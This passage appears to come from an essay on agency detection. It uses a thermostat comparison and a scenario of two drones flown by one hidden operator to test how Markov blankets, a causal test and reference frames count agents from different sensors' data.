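One test is to compare two systems in every frame, such as a working thermostat and a broken one. The working thermostat switches the heater on and off as the room cools and warms, while the broken one never changes its output. An observer who counts switching as adaptation will say that the working thermostat adapts, and one who doesn't will say that neither does. But no choice about which changes count can make the broken one adaptive, because its output never changes. The working thermostat is therefore at least as adaptive as the broken one in every frame.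 Similarly, observers in different frames measure different speeds for a car but agree on whether it hits a wall.

A similar test works for goals. If someone puts a fence across a hillside, a rolling rock stops against it, while a dog on its way to a food bowl goes around it. Assuming that the dog wants the food helps us predict the detour, whereas assuming that the rock wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to what we could already predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames, but leave open which principle is best.

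Of the conditions for agency, the boundary has the strongest claim to being called relative. But a person and a person with a stick are two systems, and whether each is an agent is a separate question. Both can be agents, and a conflict arises only when someone asks how many agents there are.

Sensors also limit which frames an observer can choose, because it can't use a frame that includes variables it can't detect. Wentworth made a similar point to Soto about summaries of a gas. Two observers with different sensors may therefore use different frames without either choosing to.

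### Two drones and one operator

Suppose someone standing behind a hedge steers two identical drones with one hand-held controller. The drones fly side by side, three metres apart, and film the same tower. They send nothing back, because the operator watches them directly. Three observers are about 300 metres from the drones.

Suppose an operator behind a hedge is flying two drones close together, about 300 metres from the sensors. A camera shows the two drones but not the operator. A coarse radar with a bandwidth of 10 megahertz can separate objects by distance only if their distances differ by at least 15 metres, and its two-degree beam is about ten metres wide at that range, so it registers the drones as one blob. A radio receiver picks up one transmitter behind the hedge. It can also decode the commands, which show that they go to two addresses but not what is at either one.

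To a newly hatched chick, both drones in this scene would seem to move by themselves. The radar would show one moving thing, and the receiver would show none.

**Markov blankets.** Suppose the operator mostly gives both drones the same commands, and each drone's movement correlates at 0.8 with those commands. Gusts of wind, which affect each drone separately, account for the rest of the movement. The two drones' movements then correlate at 0.64. The camera can't record the commands, so this is the case in which B is unseen, and nothing visible between the drones explains the correlation. An observer who wanted a boundary with no unexplained correlation across it would draw it around both drones.

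The only boundary that can be drawn from the radar's data is the edge of the blob. The receiver detects the signal, which could be part of a Markov blanket because the operator affects the drones only through it. But the receiver doesn't measure the operator or the drones, so its data can't be used to test whether they are independent given the signal, and no boundary can be drawn from it.

For the causal test, the observers have one side of the tower covered with a sheet, which makes filming from there useless. The operator learns of this and flies both drones round to the other side. The camera doesn't record the operator's commands, so the test assigns the decision to the movements they cause. Both movements serve one goal, so the test finds one agent made up of two drones. In the radar's data, it also finds one agent, the blob. The receiver's data contain decisions but no outcomes, so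 the test finds no agent there, even though the receiver is the only sensor that detects anything from the operator.

**Reference frames.** In Abel and colleagues' terms, an observer with the camera could treat each drone, or the pair, as a system, and would find no source of its actions outside it. An observer with the radar could choose only the blob. An observer with the receiver who counts transmitting as acting could choose the controller and whoever is holding it as the system.

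The observers then pool their data. They first have to work out that the signal is related to the drones, which they can do because each command comes just before a matching movement. Once they account for the commands, the drones' movements are no longer correlated, or correlate at about 0.15 if the observers recover the commands with a reliability of 0.9.

| | Camera | Radar | Receiver | Pooled data |
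|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | Around the pair of drones | Around the blob | None | Around each drone, the operator, or all three together |
| Causal test | One agent: the pair | One agent: the blob | None | One agent: the operator |
| Reference frame | Each drone or the pair | The blob | The controller and its holder | The operator, with or without the drones |

Pooling establishes that there are three bodies, two drones and one transmitter. It also corrects the causal test's mistake about where the decisions come from. The way a drone responds to a command doesn't change when the sheet goes up, so its movements no longer count as decisions. Each drone's autopilot corrects for gusts without any command, but like the thermostat, it wouldn't adapt if someone reversed the motors. The blankets still allow several answers, because a blanket around all three parts can contain smaller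 ones.

The causal test gives a single answer here, but partly by luck. If two people, each with a controller, were filming the tower together, the test would still find one agent because it merges agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error in their method. If instead one operator used the first drone to film the tower and the second to count sheep, and neither job affected the other, the test would find two agents. In both cases, observers with complete data on every command and movement could still get the wrong number of people.

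Kenton and colleagues suggest that memory might separate agents with a shared goal, since a person can normally use what they learn in making one decision when they make the next. The observers could show a warning light visible only to someone looking at the first drone. If the second drone never responds, there are probably two operators. If it does respond, there may be one operator, or two who are talking to each other.
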